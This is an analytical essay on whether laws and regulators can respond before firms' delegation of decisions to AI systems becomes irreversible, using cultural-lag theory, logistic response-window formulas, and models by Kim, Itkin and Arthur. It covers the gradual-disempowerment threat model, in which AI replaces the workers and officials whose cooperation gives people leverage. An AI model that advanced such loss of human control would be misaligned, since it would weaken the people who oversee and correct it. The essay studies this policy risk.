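# Does Institutional Response Arrive Before AI Delegation Locks In?

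## The timing question and where it comes from

Scholars have argued for about a century that laws and institutions change more slowly than the technologies they govern. The argument applies with more force to artificial intelligence. Companies and governments now hand some of their decisions to AI systems, partly because their competitors do. Legislatures, regulators, courts, unions and voters can push back, but they usually need evidence of harm first, and then time to act. The timing question is whether they will act while companies and governments can still take those decisions back.

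American forestry went through a similar sequence. Early settlers had more trees than they could use, so clearing land made sense. After the Civil War, railways, factories and a growing population drove up the demand for timber, and loggers stripped the forests of the Great Lakes region. Soil washed away and the danger of floods rose. A conservation policy began only around 1904, when Theodore Roosevelt's government started closing large tracts of public land to private claims. Closing the land could stop the cutting there but could not bring the trees back, and as late as 1922 replanting in the United States was still mostly a theory.

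*Adoption* is the spread of a practice or technology, here logging on an industrial scale. The *visibility lag* is the time between a harm beginning and institutions having usable evidence of it. The *response lag* is the time between usable evidence and a measure that officials actually enforce. *Delegation*, which has no counterpart in forestry, means handing a decision to an AI or other automated system rather than using one as a tool. A bank whose loan officers consult a credit model has adopted the model, but it has delegated only if the model approves and refuses loans by itself. The *lock-in point* is the level of delegation beyond which returning to human decision-making would take more money or effort than any actor is willing or able to spend. A comparable point in forestry is when a hillside has lost its soil, and for the bank it would be a shortage of people who still know how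 to judge a loan. The *response window* is the time between the harm becoming visible and delegation reaching the lock-in point.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The forestry example comes from William Ogburn, an American sociologist who in 1922 named the delay cultural lag. He argued that material conditions change first, and that the customs, laws and policies suited to the old conditions persist for a while before they adjust. He measured the lag most carefully for industrial accidents. Nobody had kept early national figures, so he estimated deaths from the 1913 rate of roughly one per thousand workers. About 3.5 million American men held industrial jobs in 1870. At that rate, some 3,500 of them would have died at work that year, and about 300,000 between 1870 and 1910. An injured worker could sue, but the courts allowed employers defences that made winning very hard. No state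 had a law in force that paid compensation more or less automatically until 1910, but forty had one by 1920. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

Germany had run a compensation scheme since 1884, so ignorance explains little of the later delay. Ogburn blamed legislatures that met every two years and the difficulty of getting society as a whole to consent to a change that only one class needed. Most of the wait after 1884 was response lag.

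The workers' compensation laws came about fifty years late and still worked fairly well. In a group of iron and steel plants, accident frequency fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn did not credit the laws alone. The laws only moved part of the cost of injuries onto employers, so nobody had to give up the machines. A long lag therefore does not by itself show that a response came too late, because that depends on whether the remedy requires undoing the practice.

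Measuring the lag requires deciding when the old arrangement stopped being good enough, which Ogburn admitted is often a matter of opinion. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, critics attacked it as subjective, but it survived because it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. The same problem applies to AI, where the length of the lag depends largely on when one decides the harm began.

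Ogburn's account barely addressed irreversibility. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made it central to his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Later writers call the two halves of this dilemma the information problem and the power problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why they occur together. The effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in economic life, so the process that produces the evidence also entrenches the technology. For example, nobody can observe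 what happens to credit when most banks delegate lending to AI until most banks have done so.

Collingridge wanted decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and repair it cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should forbid new technologies until someone proves them safe. Others have used the same trade-off to argue for delaying regulation, on the ground that early rules rest on poor information. His advice included keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and actively managing entrenchment. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work. For AI, the advice amounts to delaying lock-in. A firm that keeps a working human procedure beside its automated one gives a slow legislature more time to act.

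Lawyers later recast the worry as the *pacing problem*, the claim that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, argued that legislation, judicial review and the slow public-comment procedure US agencies use to write rules were all falling behind emerging technologies. Larry Downes had already stated the idea as a law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes rather welcomed this. Adam Thierer (2018), a critic of precautionary regulation writing on the Technology Liberation Front blog, also welcomes it, but with more reservations. He adds two social causes to the technical one: citizens quickly come to expect new tools, and governments have grown more dysfunctional.

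Thierer treats Collingridge's dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem that implies pre-emptive control as the remedy, which is hard to reconcile with what Collingridge recommended. Thierer himself expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before, and Ogburn's factory example supports him. But muddling through works only if late adjustment remains possible, and lock-in would rule that out. The pacing problem compares the speeds of technology and law, but whether law arrives in time also depends on when lock-in occurs. Slow law may still be in time if lock-in is far off.

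### Competition, and what models assume about institutions

Competition is the reason to fear that firms will delegate to AI before institutions respond. Suppose ten banks would all prefer a market where every bank keeps human loan officers to one where none does. A bank that keeps them while the others delegate has higher costs, decides more slowly and loses customers, while a bank that delegates when the others don't gains customers. Each bank therefore does better by delegating, whatever the others do, and one bank's restraint changes little beyond its own market share. Only a rule that binds all ten, or an agreement they can enforce, changes these incentives.

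Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect this pressure throughout the economy as AI improves, and also between states, where a government that relies on people for defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives more power to machines. They add that employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, which largely don't apply to AI systems. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon take over. This matters for lock-in because people could lose the ability to do the work while measured delegation still looked modest.

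How a formal model treats the slowing effect of law and public pressure on AI delegation matters as much as how it treats competition. An *exogenous institution* is a rule or regulator whose strength and timing the modeller fixes outside the model. An *endogenous institution* changes within the model in response to adoption, harm or political pressure.

A toy example shows how much the result depends on whether the modeller fixes the brake or lets it respond to delegation. Suppose the share of decisions that firms have delegated, *d*, grows at the rate (*a* − *b*) × *d* × (1 − *d*), where *a* is the competitive advantage that drives delegation and *b* is the strength of the brake. If the modeller fixes *b* anywhere below *a*, *d* climbs towards 1 in every run, however much harm accumulates. Now suppose the brake tightens as delegation spreads, because more people are harmed and more of them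 complain. Then *b* = *k* × *d*, where *k* is the strength of the reaction, and growth stops at *d* = *a*/*k* whenever *k* is larger than *a*. With *a* = 2 and *k* = 5, delegation settles at 40%. The technology and the competition are the same in both cases, so the disempowerment in the first results from the modeller's assumption that the brake stays fixed below *a*.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives a real example in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026). Jedlička notes that Ishizaki and Sugiyama describe their 2025 model of self-improving AI as running "under the assumption of no external disruptions", apart from limited resources. Such a model can legitimately show what would happen if nobody intervened, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

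### Gradual disempowerment and the missing opposition

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the brake weakens as delegation proceeds. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people steer them through votes, strikes and boycotts, but more fundamentally because these systems need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need police officers who will follow orders. AI that replaces workers, officials and soldiers removes that need, and with it much of people's ability to steer, since a strike is little threat to an employer who can do without the strikers.

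Their nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue. Because such a government depends less on taxes, its citizens take less part in politics and its rulers can buy the loyalty of the people whose support they need. If the parallel extends to AI, the response lag could grow while delegation is spreading.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits and supported displaced workers, citizens living on state payments would lose the leverage that paying taxes gave them, and the state would gain leverage over them. Companies would meanwhile spend part of their AI profits on lobbying against limits. This argument relies on incentives and historical analogy. It includes no rates, so we cannot tell from it whether the feedbacks would weaken before legislators reacted or long after. Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements,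 such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that reinforces the risk but none that damps it. They assume largely uninterrupted technical progress and a passive public, he says. Yet English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already struck over AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, which makes several diverging paths more likely than a single worldwide decline. He also proposes that fear of advanced AI could redirect politics before the technology arrives, an event he calls a social singularity. The visibility lag could then shrink to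 zero or even turn negative, because people would be acting on a harm they expected.

The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that police forces equipped with AI could head off protest, but they don't explain how organised opposition might grow and win. The precedents are also weaker than they look. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so they show that people resist, but not that resistance succeeds in time. He also allows that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, that his mechanisms may take decades, and that past escapes from technological traps may reflect survivorship bias. His critique makes a smooth slide look less likely, but it doesn't establish when resistance would interrupt it. The main disagreement is over whether people keep enough bargaining power, while delegation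 spreads, for their objections to have consequences. Skilled professionals have that power for as long as employers need their skills.

### Whether law lags at all

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, rejects the idea that technology leads and law follows. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she argues that law shapes what people accept as proof, who owns an invention and which risks are tolerable, and that it partly sets the conditions for discovery. In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) describes law and science as so enmeshed that researchers should examine both in the same way. According to the abstract of the 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures at the University of Oxford, the image of law as a follower "profoundly misrepresents" the relationship. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) makes a milder claim, that the complaint about law arriving too early or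 too late may be right as far as it goes but distracts from what law does while people are still making the technology.

Ogburn's own evidence supports her. An English court in 1837 and an American one in 1841 developed the defence that an employer owed nothing when a fellow worker had caused the accident, at a time when railways and factories were only beginning to spread. The law of industrial accidents had therefore moved early, in the employers' favour, and the fifty years that Ogburn counted as lag were partly the result of a legal choice. Similarly, law is already pushing firms towards AI delegation, because payroll taxes and employment rules make a person more expensive than software. Law also affects the visibility lag. If no rule requires a bank to record which loans its model refused, usable evidence of harm will take longer to appear.

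The timing question remains despite this objection, since a worker injured in 1890 still had to wait for a compensation law. But the objection does make institutional responses harder to count, because a dated list of AI statutes omits the older law on liability, employment and ownership that was already speeding up or slowing delegation before any bill mentioned artificial intelligence.

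## Models in which the response comes after a fixed delay

The simplest formal model of the timing question treats the institution as exogenous and describes it by one number, the years that pass before it acts. Delegation follows its own curve, whatever legislators do. Under these assumptions, whether the response arrives before lock-in can be calculated by hand.

### The response window

The toy example with a fixed brake already contains the curve. With *k* standing for the competitive advantage minus the brake, *a* − *b*, the delegated share *d* at time *t* is

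*d* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*t* − *m*)))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the date at which firms have delegated half of the decisions. This is the logistic curve, or S-curve. It climbs slowly at the bottom, fastest at the midpoint and slowly again near the top.

Percentages are awkward for measuring progress along an S-curve, because going from 10% to 20% takes twice as long as going from 40% to 50%. Odds are more convenient. The odds of delegation are *d*/(1 − *d*), the number of delegated decisions for each one that people still make. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 50% they are 1 to 1. On a logistic curve the odds grow exponentially all the way up, so they always take the same time to double. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*d*/(1 − *d*)). Since the odds grow exponentially, the logit rises in a straight line, by *k* every year, and the time between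 any two levels of delegation is the difference between their logits divided by *k*. Therefore

response window = [logit(*d* at lock-in) − logit(*d* when harm becomes visible)] / *k*

and a response is in time only if the response lag is shorter than this.

Suppose that harm becomes visible when firms have delegated 10% of the decisions in some line of work, and that lock-in comes at 50%. These are round numbers, not estimates. The odds that a decision is delegated then have to rise ninefold, from 1/9 to 1, which takes a little over three doublings. If early adoption doubles every year, *k* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the window is ln 9 / 0.69, or about 3.2 years. If it doubles every six months, *k* is about 1.39 and the window is 1.6 years. Halving the growth rate doubles the window, so slowing delegation helps even without stopping it.

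The table changes one input at a time from the first case.

| Case | Response window |
|---|---|
| Harm visible at 10%, lock-in at 50%, odds double every year | 3.2 years |
| Harm visible at 5% | 4.2 years |
| Harm visible at 20% | 2.0 years |
| Lock-in at 30% | 1.9 years |
| Lock-in at 70% | 4.4 years |
| Odds double every six months | 1.6 years |
| Odds double every two years | 6.3 years |
| Odds double every five years | 15.8 years |

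Moving either threshold by a plausible amount changes the window by about a year. The growth rate matters more, mainly because estimates of it differ so widely. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) scores 236 American occupations for exposure to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out whole workflows without a person stepping in. It puts the growth rate for the San Francisco Bay Area at 0.85 a year. A curve fitted to job postings gave only about 0.14, figures on companies' use of AI gave 0.25, and a forecast of how much business software will include agents gave about 2.1. In the example above, these four rates produce windows of 2.6, 15.7, 8.8 and 1.0 years, respectively. When Gupta and Kumar raised only the Bay Area rate from 0.40 to 1.20, the share of occupations passing their moderate-risk threshold by 2027 rose from 2.5% to 87.3%.

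None of these rates measures delegation itself, because a firm could advertise for AI skills, use AI somewhere and buy software that includes an agent while its employees still made every decision.

Historical rates of adoption are mostly slow. *Time for a Change* (Grubler, 1997) measured how long 265 processes of technological, economic and social change in the United States took to go from 10% to 90% of their final extent. The most common durations were between 15 and 30 years. On a logistic curve, going from 10% to 50% takes half as long as going from 10% to 90%, so a typical process from this collection would leave a window of 7.5 to 15 years. Even cars, which displaced horses from American roads in about twelve years, would have left six. Software can spread faster because it needs less new physical infrastructure. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that student use of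 generative AI at one selective college reached 80% in under two years, while computers took more than 20 years to reach that level among working-age American adults. But those students adopted a tool, and Grubler's slower rates may be the better guide where delegation requires a firm to reorganise its work.

The logistic curve also has a ceiling, which the formula above sets at 100%. If delegation in some trade levels off at 40%, it never reaches a lock-in point at 50%, so any response is in time. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, because curves with ceilings of 40% and 100% look much alike near the bottom.

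If the visibility lag is a fixed number of years, faster growth shortens the time left to respond by more than the table suggests. Suppose harm begins at 5% delegation and researchers, journalists or regulators need one year to establish it. If the odds of delegation double every year, delegation has reached 9.5% when the evidence is ready, and 3.2 years remain before it reaches 50%. If they double every six months, it has reached 17%, and only 1.1 years remain. Doubling the growth rate cuts the remaining time by about two-thirds because delegation also spreads further during the wait for evidence.

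Evidence of AI's effects may take longest to appear where AI changes the content of jobs before their number. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where mobile robots take over the carrying while workers continue to pick, pack and check. Employment statistics record the same workers in the same jobs. Liu splits the delay into an observational lag, before authorities can see deployment and its effects, an institutional lag, before they act on what they see, and a distributive lag, before support reaches the workers and regions affected. A single number for the response lag hides these distinctions. The three lags need not run in sequence, and a government that responds quickly to the cases it sees may still be late overall if it sees only a small share of all cases.

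Liu also treats a lag as ending with a new enforceable obligation, a formal regulatory review, a funded programme or actual material support, but not with a public statement or a preliminary consultation. This report defines response lag more strictly, so a review that has only begun does not end the lag, because it does not yet enforce anything.

The result can depend on which event counts as the end of the lag. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, took about 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. That is slightly longer than the 3.2-year window in the example, and most of the Act's obligations started later. At a growth rate of 0.14, the same law would have entered into force more than a decade before lock-in. A response that takes five years beats lock-in in this example only if the odds of delegation take at least 19 months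 to double.

### Kim's model of technology and law

Laws seldom take effect all at once. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (Kim, January 2026) presents the Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model, which replaces a single arrival date for the institutional response with a gradual rollout. Kim, an independent researcher, asks whether governments gain more from starting to regulate earlier or from putting rules into effect faster once they have started. The model draws on Ogburn's concept of cultural lag and on the economic historian Carlota Perez, who argued that each major technology goes through a crisis between its installation and its wide and beneficial use.

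The model has two S-curves, with time measured in years since the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first, *S*, represents the spread of the technology. Kim sets its growth rate at 1.386, which corresponds to doubling every six months, and its midpoint at one year.

The second curve, *I*, is institutional coverage, which rises from 0 when no rules are in place to 1 when they are complete. Two quantities determine the curve: the start lag, *L*, which is the time until coverage reaches 10%, and the rollout duration, *D*, which is the time it then takes to reach 90%. The logit of coverage rises from −2.2 to 2.2 during the rollout, so the curve's growth rate is about 4.39/*D*. The curve is symmetrical, so its midpoint is halfway through the rollout, at *L* + *D*/2.

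The social burden is the total area between the curves over fifteen years, counting only the periods when the technology is ahead of the rules. A burden of 1 is equivalent to one year in which the technology has spread completely and no rules exist.

Kim sets *L* and *D* from the AI Act. *L* is 1.67, the number of years from ChatGPT's launch to the law's entry into force, and *D* is 2, the number of years planned from then until its general date of application. These values give a burden of 1.51. Starting one year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2%, while halving the rollout to one year cuts it by only 30.3%. Kim concludes that governments should put something in place early, possibly guidelines or other non-binding soft law, rather than take longer to write a flawless statute. Kim warns that the percentages illustrate structural tendencies and should not be used as predictions.

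### Where the two-to-one result comes from

The advantage of an early start follows from the definition of the midpoint, *L* + *D*/2. Cutting *L* by a year moves the midpoint a full year earlier, while cutting *D* by a year moves it half a year earlier. Kim derives these two sensitivities before running the simulation and reads the simulation as confirming them, but it could hardly have come out otherwise, because when one S-curve stays ahead of another throughout, the area between them equals the distance between their midpoints. The baseline distance is 1.67 years, and subtracting 0.16 for the part of the technology curve before ChatGPT's launch leaves 1.51. The rules eventually overtake the technology in the baseline, but so late that it makes almost no difference.

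So the result depends on the assumed shape of the rollout. If a law's most important obligations took effect first, a long wait for the minor ones would matter less than Kim's symmetrical curve implies. The length of the rollout would matter more if the important ones came last, as with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

The rollout has also lengthened since Kim wrote. In June 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now shows full rollout by 2 August 2028, four years after entry into force. Rerunning Kim's formulas with *D* = 4 gives a burden of about 2.5, up from about 1.5.

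| Start lag *L* (years) | Rollout *D* (years) | Burden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 2 | 1.51 | Kim's baseline |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.54 | −64% |
| 1.67 | 1 | 1.05 | −30% |
| 1.67 | 4 | 2.53 | new baseline |
| 0.67 | 4 | 1.56 | −38% |
| 1.67 | 3 | 2.02 | −20% |
| 1.67 | 2 | 1.51 | −40% |

With the four-year rollout, halving *D* reduces the burden slightly more than starting a year earlier, which reverses Kim's ranking. Starting a year earlier still reduces it about twice as much as shortening the rollout by one year. In Kim's baseline, halving the rollout meant shortening it by one year, because it lasted two years. The early start removes nearly the same amount of burden with either rollout length, about 0.97, but the total is larger with the longer rollout, so the reduction falls from 64% to 38%. Four years is probably an upper estimate of *D*, since most of the Act's rules were due to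 apply by August 2026.

Another problem with the case for early soft law is that Kim shortens *L* by a year but keeps *D* the same, so coverage also reaches 90% a year sooner. Issuing guidelines a year early would not by itself make the binding rules arrive any sooner. If the response starts a year earlier but reaches 90% coverage on the original date, *L* falls to 0.67, *D* grows to 3, and the burden falls by about 31%, half the reduction Kim reports. Even that reduction depends on counting guidelines as 10% coverage, whereas by Liu's standard, guidance that creates no enforceable obligation would not end the lag.

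### The technology curve and the starting date

Kim's technology curve uses computing power as a proxy for adoption. Its six-month doubling time comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the computation used to train 123 milestone machine-learning systems. The paper found a doubling time of about six months between 2010 and 2022, but about ten months for the very large models that companies began to build in late 2015. Its data end before the period that Kim models. More importantly, a company can double the computation used to train its next model without any more firms using AI. Kim includes a coefficient for how much of the growth in computing turns into effects on society, but sets it to 1 and describes the result as a scenario of maximum pressure.

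The curve looks odd if read literally as adoption. It puts the technology at 20% on the day ChatGPT launched, 10% about seven months before that, 50% a year after launch and 80% a year later. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports much lower adoption among the largest American companies, at 5% in 2022, though the figure has since more than quadrupled.

Suppose instead that the technology curve starts at 5% on launch day and that the odds double once a year, which puts its midpoint in early 2027. With the start lag at 1.67 and the rollout at four years, the burden is about 0.1 instead of 2.5. The slower curve is also an assumption, and a burden of 0.1 may well be too low, since coverage in the model measures how many rules apply, not whether they work. But replacing one assumed technology curve with the other changes the burden about twenty-five-fold, far more than either policy Kim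 compares does. The growth rate had the largest effect in the response-window formula for the same reason.

Kim describes the start lag as the time before legislative discussions start, and tests a policy of starting them earlier, but measures the lag from ChatGPT's launch to the AI Act's entry into force. Discussions had started well before the launch. The Commission proposed the Act nineteen months earlier, in April 2021, and the Council of the EU adopted its negotiating position six days after the launch. The 1.67-year lag is therefore the time left in an existing legislative process when one product appeared. It doesn't measure how long Europe took to respond to evidence of harm, because a product launch is not such evidence. Starting the process a year earlier would have meant a proposal in April 2020. Kim's scenario instead amounts to having the finished law in force by August 2023,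 four months before the Council and the European Parliament agreed on its content.

### Adding a lock-in point

Kim's model has no lock-in point. Both institutions and technology are exogenous, so the technology curve would be the same if the EU had never legislated. The gap closes once the rules catch up, as though a late law could repair everything an early one would have prevented. That simplification may be reasonable for Ogburn's industrial accidents, but it is harder to justify for delegation.

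The response window can be applied to Kim's curves if the technology curve is read as delegation and a response counts as working once coverage, the share of rules in place, reaches half. If lock-in comes at 50% delegation, it arrives one year after ChatGPT's launch, when coverage is 2.5% in the baseline, 19% with the earlier start and under 1% with the faster rollout, so all three responses are too late. If lock-in comes at 80%, it arrives a year later, when coverage is 19% in the baseline, 67% with the earlier start and 32% with the faster rollout, so only the earlier start is in time. The one-year head start therefore prevents lock-in only in the second case, although the fall in burden is 64.2% in both.

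## Models in which institutions react, and in which delegation becomes hard to reverse

Kim's model leaves out how firms respond to law and how lawmakers respond to firms. In a model that includes both reactions, a late response can still work, because delegation that has gone too far can fall again. Whether real delegation could fall again depends on what firms and governments have lost in the meantime, so these models also need to explain what would cause a lock-in point.

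### A regulator that works from old information

The responsive brake in the toy example tightened the moment delegation rose. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, asked what happens when the institution reacts to the past instead. The model describes a population whose members either conform or behave in what Itkin, an independent researcher, calls a radical way. If *x* is the radical share, then

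rate of change of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × [*a* − *C* × *p*(*x* at time *t* − Δ)]

The factor *x* × (1 − *x*) produces the familiar S-curve. The advantage *a* is what an agent gains by being radical instead of conforming, *C* is the penalty, and *p* is the probability that the institution imposes it. The delay Δ enters through *p*, which depends on the radical share Δ time steps ago. The probability follows an S-curve of its own:

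*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s* × (*x* − *c*)))

Here *c* is the threshold, the share at which punishment is 50% likely, and *s* is the sharpness. The institution tightens gradually as the share rises if *s* is low, but if *s* is high it tolerates almost everything below the threshold and punishes almost everything above it.

The agents in Itkin's model are radicals facing repression, and the paper mentions content moderators and financial supervisors as institutions that act with a delay. Applying the model to AI delegation is an interpretation, in which *x* is the delegated share of decisions, *a* is the competitive advantage of delegating, and *C* × *p* is the expected loss from enforcement or public anger. The model fits delegation only loosely, because most delegation is legal when it happens and the institution's first task is often to write a rule.

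The system balances where the expected penalty equals the advantage, at *p* = *a*/*C*. No balance exists if the advantage exceeds the largest possible penalty, and then the radical share climbs to 100% however quickly the institution reacts. If a balance exists and there is no delay, Itkin proves that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. With a delay it does so only while Δ stays below

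critical delay = π / (2 × *s* × *a* × *x*\* × (1 − *x*\*) × (1 − *a*/*C*))

where *x*\* is the share at the balance. Take a sharpness of 10, an advantage of 0.5, a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The balance is then at 50%, and the critical delay is π/1.25, or about 2.5 time steps. Doubling the sharpness to 20 halves it to about 1.3.

When the delay exceeds its critical value, the population swings around the balance. As the share rises past 50%, the institution is still reacting to the lower share of a few steps earlier, so growth continues. By the time enforcement peaks, agents are already retreating, and the penalties push the share well below 50%. The institution then sees low figures and relaxes enforcement, and the share rises again. A sharper response makes each correction larger, so the swings begin at a shorter delay.

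Delay alone never drives the share to 100% in this model. Itkin proves that for any S-shaped response of this form, the swings start small just above the critical delay, grow smoothly as the delay lengthens, and settle into a regular cycle. Whether swings occur at all depends on the model, since Itkin cites earlier work on a different class of delayed dynamics in which the balance stays stable at any delay.

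### What the simulation adds

The equation treats the population as a single well-mixed group. To test it without that assumption, Itkin simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each of 500 time steps, every agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. There were three kinds of agent. Reactive agents looked only at the latest alarm level, which was out of date, and escalated when it was low. Learning agents continually updated their estimates of how well each choice had worked out, including any punishments. Fixed-policy agents chose with probabilities that never changed. Itkin ran each combination fifty times and counted a run as a runaway if the radical share exceeded 40% at any time in the second half.

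| Delay (steps) | Fixed-policy agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents give the clearest evidence that delay alone can destabilise a system. They were stable in every run without a delay and in 90% of runs with a delay of two steps, but 62% of runs were runaways at a delay of three. The learning agents did better at longer delays because remembering a punishment discourages them from exploiting every quiet period. The zeros for fixed-policy agents follow from the design, since these agents ignore the alarm and so cannot swing in response to it.

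"Runaway" is a strong word for these results, because the average radical share in the second half was at most 30% in every run that Itkin labelled this way. The runaway rate also depends on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20, raising the cut-off from 30% to 50% lowers the rate from 100% to 64%.

Firms that automate more whenever enforcement looks slack would resemble the reactive agents, and firms that remember their last fine would resemble the learners. A firm that has dismissed the people who could take decisions back from its AI systems would resemble a fixed-policy agent, which is stable because it can't respond to anything.

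Itkin concludes that institutions should shorten their delays and prefer gradual responses to sharp thresholds. In a separate test, runaways fell from 32% to 20% when the regulator learned from experience, but the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. Itkin also warns that stability erodes gradually in a mixed population, and institutions may be unable to tell the growing swings from ordinary fluctuations until a runaway has begun, so the visibility lag would be longest where the danger was greatest.

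### Overshoot with a lock-in point

The swings matter little unless delegation is hard to reverse, in which case they matter a great deal. For example, a bank that delegates during an upswing may have no loan officers left for the downswing. Itkin's model contains no lock-in point, but adding one is simple. If the penalty stops working above some share, because no firm could return to human decisions even if it wanted to, the share climbs to 100% from there and the first overshoot past that point is permanent.

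The size of the first overshoot follows from the equation. The share keeps rising until the institution sees that it has passed the balance, which happens exactly one delay after it did so. During that time the logit of the share, the logarithm of the odds introduced earlier, can rise by at most *a* per time step. Therefore

logit(peak) ≤ logit(*x*\*) + *a* × Δ

The table gives the first peak for the example above, starting from a share of 2%. The middle column comes from integrating Itkin's equation numerically at a sharpness of 10. The right-hand column assumes an institution that does nothing below 50% and applies the full penalty above it.

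| Delay (time steps) | First peak, gradual response | First peak, abrupt response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 2 | 61% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 66% | 78% |
| 5 | 87% | 92% |

With a lock-in point at 60%, a delay of two steps is already too long, even though it is shorter than the critical delay and the swings would have died out by themselves. Staying below the critical delay therefore does not rule out lock-in, because a single peak can cause it before swings start to repeat.

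For an abrupt institution, the inequality becomes an equality, which can be rearranged into the formula for the response window, with the balance as the starting level. An institution that starts reacting only at the threshold therefore leaves the first race unchanged. A gradual institution does better because it starts to push back before the threshold is reached.

Competition can also cause lock-in even when institutions respond without delay. If better AI raises the advantage from 0.5 to 0.9 while the penalty stays at 1, the balance moves from 50% to 72%. Delegation would then pass a lock-in point at 70% even if the institution enforced its rule instantly.

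### Increasing returns

So far the lock-in point has been an assumption, but economists have a well-developed account of how one can arise from ordinary choices. That account began with work on competing technologies, such as petrol and steam cars. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) argued that chance early events can lead an economy to settle on one technology, that this technology may be the worse one, and that standard taxes or subsidies may then fail to dislodge it.

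Arthur's model assumes that two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive in random order, and half naturally prefer A while the other half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from its use. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the debate, gives Arthur's numbers. Someone who prefers A initially gets 10 from A and 8 from B, someone who prefers B gets the reverse, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

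At first everyone follows their own taste, so one technology's lead over the other wanders like the running total of a series of coin tosses. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B get more from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. With these payoffs that takes roughly 400 adopters on average, and nobody can know in advance which technology will win. The earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes the boundary as an absorbing barrier, meaning that the process cannot leave once it arrives. If adoption instead made each technology less attractive, for example by driving up the price of its inputs, the barriers would push the lead back towards the middle and both technologies would survive.

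The payoffs also show why late policy is expensive. At the start, people who prefer B choose it without a subsidy. Once A leads by 100 adopters, they need a subsidy of more than 8 to choose B, and people who prefer A need more than 12. Both figures rise by 1 for every ten further adopters of A. A modest subsidy could have kept B in use early on but would achieve nothing later.

In Arthur's model, the two competing technologies might be full delegation and AI used as a tool by people who still decide. Each new adopter would make delegation more attractive if suppliers improved their products with use and universities stopped training loan officers. But human judgement might instead become more valuable as it became rarer, because a bank with experienced staff could win the borrowers that other banks' models misjudge. The model would then predict a lasting mixture of the two. Arthur also assumes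 that adopters never switch, whereas a firm can cancel a software contract.

### The objection that markets prevent bad lock-in

In another of Arthur's examples, A gives a return of 10 at first and B a return of 4, but for every ten adopters A's return rises by 1 and B's by 3. B is better once thirty people have adopted it, yet each newcomer chooses A because its return is higher at the time. Puffert describes a critique by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who replied in 1995 that people would not be so passive. If B is going to be worth more, its owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the loss later. Where people can foresee the outcomes and coordinate, they have good reason to avoid the worse one.

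Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first, history affects the outcome without making it inefficient. In the second, the outcome is worse than some alternative, but nobody could have foreseen this or arranged the alternative at an acceptable cost. In the third, people could have achieved a better outcome but didn't. They doubted that anyone had found a real case of the third degree. They thought even the QWERTY keyboard layout was at most 2–6% less efficient than its rival, too little to justify retraining typists.

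Defenders of path dependence answered that the interesting cases involve poor foresight. The economist Paul David had already argued in 1987 that lock-in may happen before anyone knows the payoffs. This is an economic version of Collingridge's dilemma, and Liebowitz and Margolis would class it as second-degree path dependence. Neither side denies that a society can end up with an outcome it would not have chosen with better information, so the dispute does not settle the timing question.

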